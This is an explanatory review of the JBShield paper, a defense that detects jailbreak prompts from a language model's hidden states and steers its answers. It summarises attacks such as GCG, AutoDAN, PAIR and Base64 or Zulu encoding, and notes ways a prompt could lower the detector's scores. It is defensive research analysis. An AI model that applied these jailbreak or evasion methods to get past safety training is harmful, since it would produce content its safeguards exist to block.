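# JBShield: detecting jailbreak prompts and steering a language model's response through its internal concepts

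## The finding behind JBShield: two concepts in a jailbreak prompt

JBShield defends large language models, the systems behind chatbots, against jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues introduced the method in *JBShield*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle in August 2025. Six of the ten authors work at Wuhan University, and the others work at the University at Buffalo, Xi'an Jiaotong University and City University of Hong Kong.

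JBShield detects jailbreak prompts from the numbers a model computes between its input and output, whereas many defenses examine the input or output text. It checks these numbers for two signals, one for harmful content and one for pressure to comply. If a prompt shows both, JBShield flags it and edits the numbers so that the model answers safely. The design relies on an empirical claim about what happens inside a model when a jailbreak works, and other researchers' results only partly support that claim.

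### Hidden states and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the vector a layer computes for a token is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Mistral-7B, one of the models in the JBShield experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The last token's hidden state can contain information from all the earlier tokens, and the model uses it to predict the next token, so Zhang and colleagues use it to represent the whole prompt.

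According to the linear representation hypothesis, a high-level concept corresponds to a direction (strictly, a small subspace) in this 4,096-dimensional space. A prompt that involves the concept has a hidden state shifted along that direction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions. Adding a vector along one of these directions to the hidden states while a model runs can change how the model behaves. This technique is called steering.

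Researchers compare the directions of two vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Because of this division, the result depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The models, attacks and prompts

Zhang and colleagues studied five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters: Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-7B from July 2023, Mistral-7B from December 2023 and Llama3-8B from April 2024. They used nine attacks, which they sorted into five families.

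- Manually designed: in-the-wild prompts (IJP), which users wrote and shared on social media.
- Optimization-based: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that often looks like gibberish, and SAA, which combines a handwritten template with random search.
- Template-based: AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves role-play texts, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.
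- Linguistics-based: DrAttack, which takes the request apart and reassembles it in a new context, and Puzzler, which gives clues in place of the request.
- Encoding-based: translation into Zulu, and Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters.

The benign prompts are 850 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The 850 harmful prompts are requests stated plainly, with no jailbreak technique. They come from two public collections, AdvBench (520) and HEx-PHI (330). There are 32,600 jailbreak prompts, 6,520 for each of five models. For each model, seven attacks contribute 850 prompts each, DrAttack contributes 520, and Puzzler contributes 50. The last two contribute fewer because they rely on paid OpenAI models. The total somewhat overstates the variety, because the Base64 prompts are the same for every model and are counted five times.

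### How the method extracts a concept

The toxic concept is the direction that separates harmful prompts from benign ones. The procedure for finding it starts by randomly pairing equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Ideally, the two prompts in a pair would differ only in harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues concede that real datasets do not offer such pairs, but argue from their detection results that random pairs are good enough.

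For each pair, the method subtracts the benign prompt's last-token hidden state at a given layer from the harmful prompt's. The differences become the rows of a matrix $D$. With 30 pairs on Mistral-7B, $D$ has 30 rows and 4,096 columns.

Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Each pattern consists of one direction in hidden-state space and a weight for each row. JBShield keeps only the top direction, the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\|Dv\|^2$, the sum of the squared lengths of the 30 differences along $v$. One pair might contrast a cake recipe with a phishing email and the next a poem with a bomb, so the differences due to topic point in many directions, while a shift that all the pairs share adds up along one. When the shared shift dominates, $v$ lies close to the direction of the average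 difference, which is the more common way to compute such directions.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ fit the matrix equally well. The published algorithm has no step for choosing the sign, so a reimplementation should add one, such as checking that harmful prompts project higher onto $v$ than benign ones do.

To find out what $v$ means, the method multiplies it by the model's output embedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model normally uses this matrix after the last layer to score candidates for the next token. Here, the multiplication scores every token against $v$, and the method uses the highest-scoring tokens to describe the concept. *JailbreakLens* (2024) decodes the hidden states of jailbreak prompts with the same kind of projection, known as the logit lens.

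The same steps give the other directions when applied to different pairs of prompts. For each attack, pairing jailbreak prompts with benign ones gives a second version of the toxic concept, and pairing them with plain harmful ones gives a version of the jailbreak concept.

### Two claims and the words behind them

Zhang and colleagues find that a safety-trained model still recognizes harmful content inside a jailbreak prompt, with the toxic concept active much as it is in plain harmful prompts. They argue that a jailbreak leaves this recognition in place but adds a second concept, the jailbreak concept, which overrides the toxic concept's effect and pushes the model to comply instead of refusing.

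Their main evidence is the word lists. For layer 24 of Mistral-7B the four top words are as follows.

| Prompts | Toxic concept | Jailbreak concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical | |
| IJP | understood, received, Received, hell | understood, Hello, received, interpreted |
| GCG | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| SAA | sure, Sure, sorry, assured | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT |
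| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| PAIR | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethica | yes, sure, Sure, Subject |
| DrAttack | caution, sorry, unfortunately, Sorry | sure, Sure, response, Response |
| Puzzler | bekan, implement, pdata, erste | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |
| Zulu | translate, sorry, transl, Translation | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated |
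| Base64 | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received, reception |

GCG and PAIR fit the first claim very well, since their word lists are almost identical to the one for plain harmful prompts. AutoDAN and DrAttack also have "caution" among their top words. For SAA, Zulu and Base64, the only trace is an apology, "sorry" or "unfortunately", and the lists for in-the-wild prompts and Puzzler have neither kind of word. Four of the nine attacks therefore clearly support the claim on this model. The evidence for in-the-wild prompts is stronger on Llama3-8B, where the toxic list contains "Illegal", "legality" and "unethical". On Vicuna-13B, the toxic list for Zulu begins with "South", "Johannes" and "Ubuntu", which relate to the language rather than to harm.

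In most of the weak cases the two columns of the table nearly coincide, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Write $J$, $H$ and $B$ for the average hidden states of jailbreak, harmful and benign prompts. Then

$$J - B = (J - H) + (H - B).$$

The toxic direction computed from jailbreak prompts approximates the left side, so it already contains the jailbreak concept. If an attack changes a prompt's form drastically, as Base64 does, the direction reflects the form much more than the harm. Benign requests in the same form would be the natural control, but the word lists don't include one.

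The second claim has a similar problem. "Sure" and "yes" appear for SAA, PAIR and DrAttack, and "understood" appears for in-the-wild prompts. But AutoDAN's words describe role-play, and those for the two encoding attacks describe decoding and translating. These are features of the prompt's form, and calling them pressure to comply takes further interpretation. Zhang and colleagues also count GCG among the attacks with a compliance signal, but its list on Mistral-7B contains no such word, and among the other four models only Vicuna-7B's list includes "sure". Fragments like "CHANT" and "bekan" recur across unrelated attacks, so they probably reflect a quirk of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also filtered the lists, removing unreadable characters and keeping only words they could interpret.

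No list can show a cause, because a list only describes how two groups of prompts differ on average, and a difference can accompany compliance without producing it. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) also separate jailbreak from benign prompts by their hidden states in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, and they expressly decline to treat good separation at a layer as evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. The JBShield paper also describes no step that removes failed jailbreak attempts, and in a later test undefended Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to only 40% of Base64 prompts and 48% of Zulu ones. The "sorry" and "unfortunately" in those rows may therefore come from prompts that the model was about to refuse. Causal evidence has to come from intervening on the direction, which JBShield's steering step does.

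### Do jailbreaks hide the harm or override it?

Other groups have found that jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal that JBShield takes to be intact. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four models, including two Vicuna models of the same version as those in the JBShield tests. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request into a harmless one with mostly the same words, which gives much cleaner pairs than random matching, and took the average difference in hidden states as a harmfulness direction. They then looked only at jailbreaks that had worked. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states of these prompts were clearly less similar to that direction than those of the plain requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B and small in MPT-7B. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding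 Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, report a related pattern, in which successful attacks move a harmful prompt further toward the harmless region than failed ones do, though less consistently in Gemma-7B.

These results contradict JBShield less than they seem to, because a signal can be weaker in a jailbreak prompt than in a plain harmful prompt and still be stronger than in a benign one. JBShield's extraction returns a vector of length one, which discards the signal's strength, so the word lists could not have revealed a weakening. Weakening also does not fully explain why jailbreaks succeed. Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of the drop and the success of an attack. On Qwen1.5-14B, a role-play jailbreak called "evil confidant" lowered the harm signal comparatively little and still succeeded 97% of the time. They describe their evidence on this point as correlational.

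Their other main result supports JBShield's second claim. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average difference between requests with and without it, a vector close to JBShield's jailbreak concept. These vectors resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting one type's vector usually stopped jailbreaks of other types too, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left more than half of them working. Many jailbreaks therefore seem to share something that lies along these directions, though "jailbreak concept" may not be the best name for it.

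The name matters more for the toxic concept. In July 2025 Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model encodes its judgment of harm and its inclination to refuse separately, at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model accepts cluster with those of harmful requests that it refuses. A chat template then adds a few tokens to close the user's turn. At the last of these, the accepted harmful requests cluster with harmless ones, because the hidden states there group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. In Llama 2 the directions for harmfulness and refusal have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

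To check that the difference is causal, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal overall, but that the harm signal stayed strong for some of these prompts. This is good evidence that a model can recognize harm and comply anyway.

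It also suggests that JBShield's toxic concept may be largely a refusal concept. JBShield reads the last token of the input, and if that token belongs to the chat template, then on this account it mostly carries information about refusal. The word lists also support this. For plain harmful prompts, Llama2-7B yields "Sorry", "cannot", "I" and "sorry", which are how a refusal begins and give little evidence of whether the model has judged the request harmful.

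Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three attacks. DAN, a persona prompt, suppresses refusal and leaves the harm signal alone. With PAIR, the harm signal turns negative while refusal stays active, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that jailbreaks generally suppress refusal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppresses both signals and lands close to benign prompts. If JBShield's toxic concept is largely refusal, PAIR should trigger it and persona prompts should not. The Mistral-7B word lists are consistent with this, with "caution" and "warning" for PAIR and only "understood" and "received" for in-the-wild prompts. Llama3-8B does not fit, since its in-the-wild list is full of words about illegality. CodeAttack is the most worrying pattern for the defense, because JBShield flags a prompt only when the toxic concept is active,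 and CodeAttack leaves little of either signal at the point where JBShield measures it.

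## Building, running and judging the detector

JBShield-D, the defense's detector, tests whether a prompt has moved the model's hidden states toward both the toxic and the jailbreak directions. Calibrating it takes 30 benign prompts, 30 plain harmful prompts and 30 jailbreak prompts from one type of attack. Running it adds very little computation, because the model already computes the hidden states when it processes the prompt.

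### Calibrating the two tests

Write $e^l(x)$ for the last token's hidden state at layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $x$. Some layers separate the classes of prompt better than others, so Zhang and colleagues choose one layer for each concept. For the toxic concept, they pair each harmful prompt $h_i$ with a benign prompt $b_i$ and average the cosine similarities of the $n$ pairs at every layer:

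$$S^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(e^l(h_i),\, e^l(b_i)\big).$$

The toxic layer $l_t$ is the one with the lowest average similarity. The jailbreak layer $l_j$ is found in the same way, using pairs of jailbreak and harmful prompts. The rule is quick but crude, because the average is also low at a layer where all prompts differ a lot from one another, whatever their class. Comparing this average with the average similarity between two prompts from the same class would show whether the layer separates the classes.

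Calibration then computes two averages and two directions. The vector $\bar b$ is the mean hidden state of the benign prompts at layer $l_t$, and $\bar h$ is the mean hidden state of the harmful prompts at layer $l_j$. The toxic direction $v_t$ and the jailbreak direction $v_j$ come from the singular value decomposition described earlier, applied at the same two layers. A prompt's two scores are

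$$s_t = \cos\big(e^{l_t}(x)-\bar b,\; v_t\big), \qquad s_j = \cos\big(e^{l_j}(x)-\bar h,\; v_j\big).$$

Each score measures how closely the prompt's displacement from an average lines up with a concept direction.

The last step is to set a threshold for each score using Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the toxic threshold $T_t$, the method scores the harmful and benign calibration prompts and picks the cutoff with the highest J. It sets the jailbreak threshold $T_j$ the same way, using the jailbreak and harmful prompts. JBShield-D flags a prompt only if $s_t \ge T_t$ and $s_j \ge T_j$.

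Anyone who deploys the detector should probably adjust these thresholds. Youden's J weights the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally, but in most services harmless prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks. The thresholds also come from the same prompts that produced the directions, so the classes will look better separated than they are on new prompts. Finally, $T_t$ is set using only plain harmful prompts and benign ones. If a jailbreak weakens the harm signal, as Ball and colleagues found for successful jailbreaks, its score can fall below $T_t$ even when the plain request would score above it.

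### A worked example

To score a new prompt, Zhang and colleagues put its displacement into a matrix with a single row and run the singular value decomposition on that. This is more machinery than the step needs. A single row has only one direction, so the decomposition returns the displacement divided by its length, possibly with the sign flipped. An implementation can do the division directly and avoid the sign problem. With $d = e^{l_t}(x)-\bar b$, the toxic score is simply

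$$s_t = \frac{d\cdot v_t}{\|d\|},$$

which depends on the direction in which the prompt moved and not on how far it moved.

This example uses two-dimensional hidden states. At the toxic layer, let the benign mean be (1, 0), the toxic direction (0, 1) and the prompt's hidden state (1.3, 0.4). The prompt's displacement from the mean is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the toxic score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. At the jailbreak layer, let the harmful mean be (0, 1), the jailbreak direction (1, 0) and the prompt's hidden state (0.6, 1.8). The displacement is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the jailbreak score is 0.6. If the thresholds are 0.6 for the toxic score and 0.5 for the jailbreak score, both scores exceed them and JBShield-D flags the prompt.

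If the hidden state at the toxic layer is instead (1.8, 0.4), the prompt still lies 0.4 along the toxic direction, but the displacement is (0.8, 0.4), with a length of about 0.89, and the score drops to 0.45. The toxic test fails and the prompt gets through, although the harm signal is as strong as before. An attack could cause this by changing the prompt in an unrelated way, such as adding an odd format or a long story.

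Conversely, a hidden state of (1.03, 0.04) scores 0.8 even though it is very close to the benign mean. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, a small random displacement tends to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so benign prompts should rarely score this high by chance.

### Detection results

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on all five models and all nine attacks, calibrating it separately for each attack. They report accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks) and recall (the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags). Each cell in the table below shows accuracy, then F1.

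| Attack | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| GCG | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| SAA | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
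| PAIR | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| DrAttack | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Puzzler | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Zulu | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Base64 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

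JBShield-D averages 0.95 accuracy and 0.94 F1. In-the-wild prompts and PAIR are the hardest attacks to detect overall, and both consist of fluent English without a strange format. Llama Guard, a separate language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify harmful content, was the best of the five competing detectors, averaging 0.62 accuracy and 0.75 F1. It beat JBShield-D on DrAttack prompts for Mistral-7B, with 0.84 accuracy and 0.91 F1.

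Llama Guard's scores may understate how well it works. The Base64 prompts are the same for all five models, so a classifier that reads only the prompt should score about the same on each. But Llama Guard's score on these prompts falls from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 0.35 for Llama2-7B. It probably read the models' answers too, in which case every jailbreak that a model refused could count as a miss.

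### What the accuracy column measures

Zhang and colleagues write that they used equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts in each test. A detector that flags nothing would then have an accuracy of 0.50, because it is right about every benign prompt. Yet many of the competing detectors have a reported accuracy of 0.00. The accuracy figures therefore seem to be recall, the share of jailbreaks caught. If so, only the F1 scores reflect false positives.

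F1 makes it possible to work out the false positive rate. If $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, then on a balanced set

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2R}{1+R+F}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{2R}{\text{F1}} - 1 - R.$$

Results for the perplexity filter, a simpler competing method, help check whether the first number in each pair is recall. The filter flags text to which GPT-2, an older language model, assigns low probability. On Mistral-7B it scores 0.33 and 0.48 against GCG, and 0.95 and 0.95 against Zulu. If the first numbers are recall, its false positive rate is about 5% in both cases, as expected from the same filter on the same kind of benign prompt.

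On this reading, JBShield-D's scores on Mistral-7B with in-the-wild prompts (0.84 and 0.86) imply that it wrongly flags about 11% of benign prompts. If 0.84 is true accuracy instead, the detector catches about 98% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flags about 30% of the benign prompts. Among 10,000 prompts with 10 jailbreaks, the first reading gives roughly 1,100 false alarms and the second roughly 3,000.

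The published numbers do not settle whether JBShield-D's reported accuracy is true accuracy or recall, and the paper may mix the two. For PAIR on Llama3-8B, the reported accuracy of 0.77 and F1 of 0.86 fit only recall, since true accuracy would require the detector to catch more than 100% of the jailbreaks. But in a test of smaller calibration sets on Mistral-7B, PAIR has an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18, which fit only true accuracy, since a recall of 0.55 on a balanced set would give an F1 of at least 0.43. The row for 30 calibration prompts in that test is identical to the Mistral-7B column above, so the 30% figure remains possible.

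Only 20 of Puzzler's 50 prompts remain after calibration. If the test set were balanced, the result for Vicuna-13B (1.00 and 0.75) would mean that the detector wrongly flagged two thirds of the benign prompts, although it flags almost none on the same model for the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues probably tested Puzzler against all 820 remaining benign prompts, where 13 false positives would be enough to produce an F1 of 0.75. They also report a Puzzler result for 50 calibration prompts, which should have left none for testing.

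All of this is inferred from the printed results. Zhang and colleagues have archived their software publicly, and anyone who relies on the numbers should check the metric in the evaluation code.

### What the artifact evaluation certifies

Zhang and colleagues received all three badges that the USENIX Security Symposium awards after independent evaluators examine a paper's code and data: available, functional and reproduced. Every accepted paper must receive the available badge, which certifies that the public can retrieve the material permanently, according to USENIX's *Badges*. USENIX's *Submission instructions* describe the other two as optional and more advanced. The functional badge requires that the software work as the paper leads readers to expect, according to USENIX's *Badges* for another of its conferences. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced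 Badges* explains that a reproduced badge indicates that independent evaluators could use the material to reproduce the paper's key claims.

One of JBShield's key claims is an average detection accuracy of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues provide a script that repeats the detection tests in about four hours on at least two graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The badge is good evidence that their code and data produce roughly the published numbers. It does not show that the numbers in the accuracy column are in fact accuracies, or that the detector works on other prompts.

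They also warn that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts and with the small samples for DrAttack and Puzzler. The paper gives one number per cell, with no range over repeated draws, so differences of a few points between cells may mean little.

### How much depends on the calibration prompts

Zhang and colleagues chose 30 prompts per class after trying 10 to 50 on Mistral-7B. The number of prompts mattered most for PAIR, where F1 rose from 0.18 with 10 prompts to 0.84 with 20 and 0.86 with 30. For Zulu and Base64, F1 reached 0.99 with 10. For in-the-wild prompts, F1 fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.84 with 50, and for DrAttack it fell from 0.85 to 0.77. They attribute these declines to overfitting, which is an odd explanation because more data usually reduces overfitting. The smaller sets may have done better by chance, or a single direction may be a poor fit for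 a varied collection of prompts.

A bigger problem is that the jailbreak layer, direction and threshold are specific to one attack. Every result in the table comes from a detector that had been given 30 examples of the attack it was tested on. *Alert* (2026) argues that this kind of test misses the realistic case, in which new attacks keep appearing and the defender has no examples of them.

A real service also doesn't know which known attack a prompt uses. It could run all nine jailbreak tests and flag a prompt that tests positive on any of them, but each extra test adds chances for a false alarm. The toxic test limits these false alarms. It doesn't depend on the attack, so all nine detectors can share it, and a prompt that tests negative for toxicity isn't flagged, whatever the jailbreak tests find. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how to combine the detectors.

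Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on Mistral-7B by calibrating the detector with one attack and testing it on another. In most combinations, accuracy stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86. On AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64, both stayed above 0.90 whichever attack was used for calibration. These results fit Ball and colleagues' finding that the directions for different jailbreaks resemble one another. Puzzler was the exception, with an accuracy of about 0.75 and an F1 below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect false positives. The test included so few Puzzler prompts that even a moderate false positive rate would lower F1 sharply.

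Another test used 100 in-the-wild prompts that had worked on all five models, 30 for calibration and 70 for testing. Accuracy was 0.88 on Mistral-7B, 0.87 on Vicuna-7B, 0.86 on Llama3-8B, 0.84 on Llama2-7B and 0.79 on Vicuna-13B. These figures may be a better guide than the main results, because every prompt is known to work. Most are close to the earlier accuracies for in-the-wild prompts, but Vicuna-13B drops from 0.99. Ball and colleagues found a weakened harm signal in that model, which may explain the drop, though 70 test prompts are too few to tell.

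Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the concept directions improve detection by replacing them with a simpler detector, which measures how similar a prompt's hidden state is to the average benign and harmful ones. Its average F1 was 0.62, against 0.94 for JBShield-D. The gain varied widely by attack. The simpler detector reached an F1 of 1.00 for Base64 on every model and beat JBShield-D on Puzzler for three of the five, but it scored between 0.00 and 0.46 for GCG. The directions help most when a jailbreak still resembles an ordinary request. Part of the gain may come from the extra data, since the simpler detector had no jailbreak prompts among its reference points. A standard linear classifier trained on the same 90 prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

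### False alarms on harmless prompts

The benign prompts in the main tests are ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. The false positive rate was 6% on Mistral-7B, 4% on Vicuna-7B and zero on the other three models, an average of 2%. This is a good result, but these prompts have no jailbreak wrapper, so the jailbreak test can keep them from being flagged as attacks even if the toxic test mistakes them for toxic.

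In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues took 850 of AutoDAN's prompts and replaced the harmful content with harmless content, keeping the role-play wrapper. The toxic test should then mark none of them as toxic. The number it marked was as follows.

| Model | Marked toxic, of 850 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 692 | 81% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 686 | 81% |
| Llama2-7B | 23 | 3% |
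| Llama3-8B | 57 | 7% |

On three models, the toxic test mostly distinguishes harmful role-play from harmless role-play, which is the paper's best evidence that the test responds to content. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, it mostly responds to the role-play wrapper. Zhang and colleagues write that performance "slightly declined" on these two models, but 19% of prompts were handled correctly, compared with 91% to 97% on the other three.

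The main results don't show this failure. AutoDAN detection on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B looks nearly perfect because the benign prompts in that evaluation contain no role-play, so a detector can succeed by recognizing the wrapper alone. If both of the detector's checks respond to the wrapper, requiring both gives harmless users little protection. An operator whose users write fiction or give the model a persona should repeat this test with their own harmless prompts before enabling the detector.

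## Steering the model's answer and measuring the effect

When JBShield-D flags a prompt, JBShield-M edits the model's hidden states and lets the model generate its own answer. It adds the toxic direction $v_t$ at layer $l_t$ and subtracts the jailbreak direction $v_j$ at layer $l_j$, using the same directions and layers as detection. These edits are meant to strengthen the signal that leads to refusal and weaken the one that leads to compliance.

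### Computing the two edits

The calibration set determines how large each edit is. The dot product of a hidden state with a unit vector is called its projection, and it measures how far the state lies along that direction. Zhang and colleagues take the average projection for each class of prompt and use the difference between two classes as the scale:

$$\delta_t = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(e^{l_t}\cdot v_t) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{benign}}(e^{l_t}\cdot v_t),$$

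$$\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{jailbreak}}(e^{l_j}\cdot v_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(e^{l_j}\cdot v_j).$$

With $H^l$ for the matrix of hidden states at layer $l$, one row per token, the edits are

$$H^{l_t} \leftarrow H^{l_t} + \delta_t v_t, \qquad H^{l_j} \leftarrow H^{l_j} - \delta_j v_j.$$

Suppose harmful prompts have an average projection of 5 on the toxic direction and benign prompts an average of 2. The scale is the difference, 3, and adding it moves a jailbreak prompt's projection from 4 to 7. If jailbreak prompts average 6 on the jailbreak direction and harmful prompts average 2, the scale is 4, and subtracting it lowers a projection of 5 to 1. At the edited layer, everything perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

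Subtracting the jailbreak direction therefore brings an average jailbreak prompt back to where plain harmful prompts lie on that direction. Adding the toxic direction can push a jailbreak prompt well past the average harmful prompt, because the jailbreak prompt usually carries some toxic signal already. In the example, it reaches 7, while the average harmful prompt is at 5.

The arbitrary sign of a singular vector can break the detector, but it doesn't affect steering, because flipping $v_t$ also flips the sign of $\delta_t$ and leaves the product $\delta_t v_t$ unchanged. Two other parts of the design are riskier. The formulas shift every token's hidden state, but the directions and scales are computed from last tokens only. The scale at the higher layer is also computed from runs without any edit, even though the edit at the lower layer changes the higher layer's input.

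Zhang and colleagues point out that the scale stays constant as the text grows, even though each new token changes the text's overall meaning and the strength of its concepts. They suggest a scale that adapts. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked how hidden states changed while models answered jailbreak prompts. The states often started among those of benign prompts and drifted toward those of harmful ones. This happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. They did not test JBShield, and their results don't show whether a constant scale ends up too weak or too strong.

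### Attack success with and without steering

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues ran the nine attacks against all five models, nominally with 50 prompts for each pairing of attack and model. They took the in-the-wild, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64 prompts from their dataset. For the other five attacks, they generated new prompts against the defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones.

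The JBShield paper compares JBShield-M with five other defenses. The two strongest of these were SafeDecoding, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to favor safe next tokens, and In-Context Defense, which adds an example of a refused request to the prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate across the nine attacks.

| Model | No defense | JBShield-M | Best competing defense |
|---|---|---|---|
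| Mistral-7B | 77% | 10% | In-Context Defense, 56% |
| Vicuna-7B | 69% | 3% | SafeDecoding, 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64% | 0.2% | SafeDecoding, 2% |
| Llama2-7B | 44% | 0.2% | SafeDecoding, 16% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | 0.2% | In-Context Defense, 7% |

Zhang and colleagues report that average attack success falls from 61% to 2%, though the 45 individual results average 2.6%, which rounds to 3%. Mistral-7B accounts for nearly three quarters of the remaining successes. On that model, GCG still succeeded 36% of the time and in-the-wild prompts 24%. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded 18% of the time against JBShield-M and never against SafeDecoding. But SafeDecoding barely helped Llama3-8B, where 45% of attacks still worked, and JBShield-M was the only defense that did well on all five models.

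Zhang and colleagues classified most answers as safe or unsafe with an automatic judge, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench. To check the judge, they labeled 50 samples per attack by hand. Its F1 against these labels was at least 0.94 on every model for GCG and AutoDAN. It did so badly on Zulu and Base64 that they judged those answers by hand in the main test. They kept the automatic judge for in-the-wild prompts, although its F1 there was only 0.52 to 0.82 on four of the five models. The 24% for Mistral-7B, where the judge's F1 was 0.67, is therefore a rough figure.

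### Steering or a fixed refusal?

When the detector flags a prompt, Zhang and colleagues want the model to produce "targeted safe content" suited to the request. They object that a standard refusal, though simpler, would end the interaction with a canned message. Steering could matter most to someone whose harmless prompt the detector flags by mistake, since the model might still give a useful answer.

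The tests in JBShield do not measure this benefit because they count unsafe answers without assessing the quality of safe ones. A helpful explanation, a curt refusal and irrelevant text can all count as a successful defense.

A fixed refusal seems about as safe as steering. With a fixed refusal, attacks could succeed only with prompts that the detector misses. If the reported detection accuracy of 0.95 is really recall, the detector misses about 5% of jailbreak prompts. If 61% of these work, about 3% of all attempts succeed, about the same as with steering.

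This comparison is rough because the prompts generated against the defended model may be harder to detect than those in the detection test. In-the-wild prompts avoid that problem, since both tests draw them from the same dataset. On Mistral-7B, 56% of these prompts succeed without a defense and the detector misses at most 16%, so about 9% should still succeed with a fixed refusal. With steering, 24% succeeded, so steering seems to have failed on a fair number of prompts that the detector caught. An operator who only needs to block unsafe answers should try the fixed refusal first.

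### How much can 50 prompts tell?

With JBShield-M, the attack success rate is zero in 33 of the 45 combinations of attack and model. But a small test can't rule out a low success rate. A result of 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, because an attack with that rate would still fail all 50 times in about one test in 22.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars gives an interval of zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. In simulations with 100 questions or fewer, they found that the formula's intervals contained the true value less often than they should. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7% for 0 successes in 50 attempts, and from 24% to 50% for GCG on Mistral-7B, which had 18 successes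 in 50.

Some of the tests probably used only 20 prompts instead of 50. Without a defense, Puzzler succeeded 95% of the time on three models and 45% of the time on a fourth. Those rates are possible with 20 prompts but not with 50, and exactly 20 Puzzler prompts remain after calibration. Many of the competing defenses' results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR also fit 20 prompts and not 50. With 20 prompts, a result of zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

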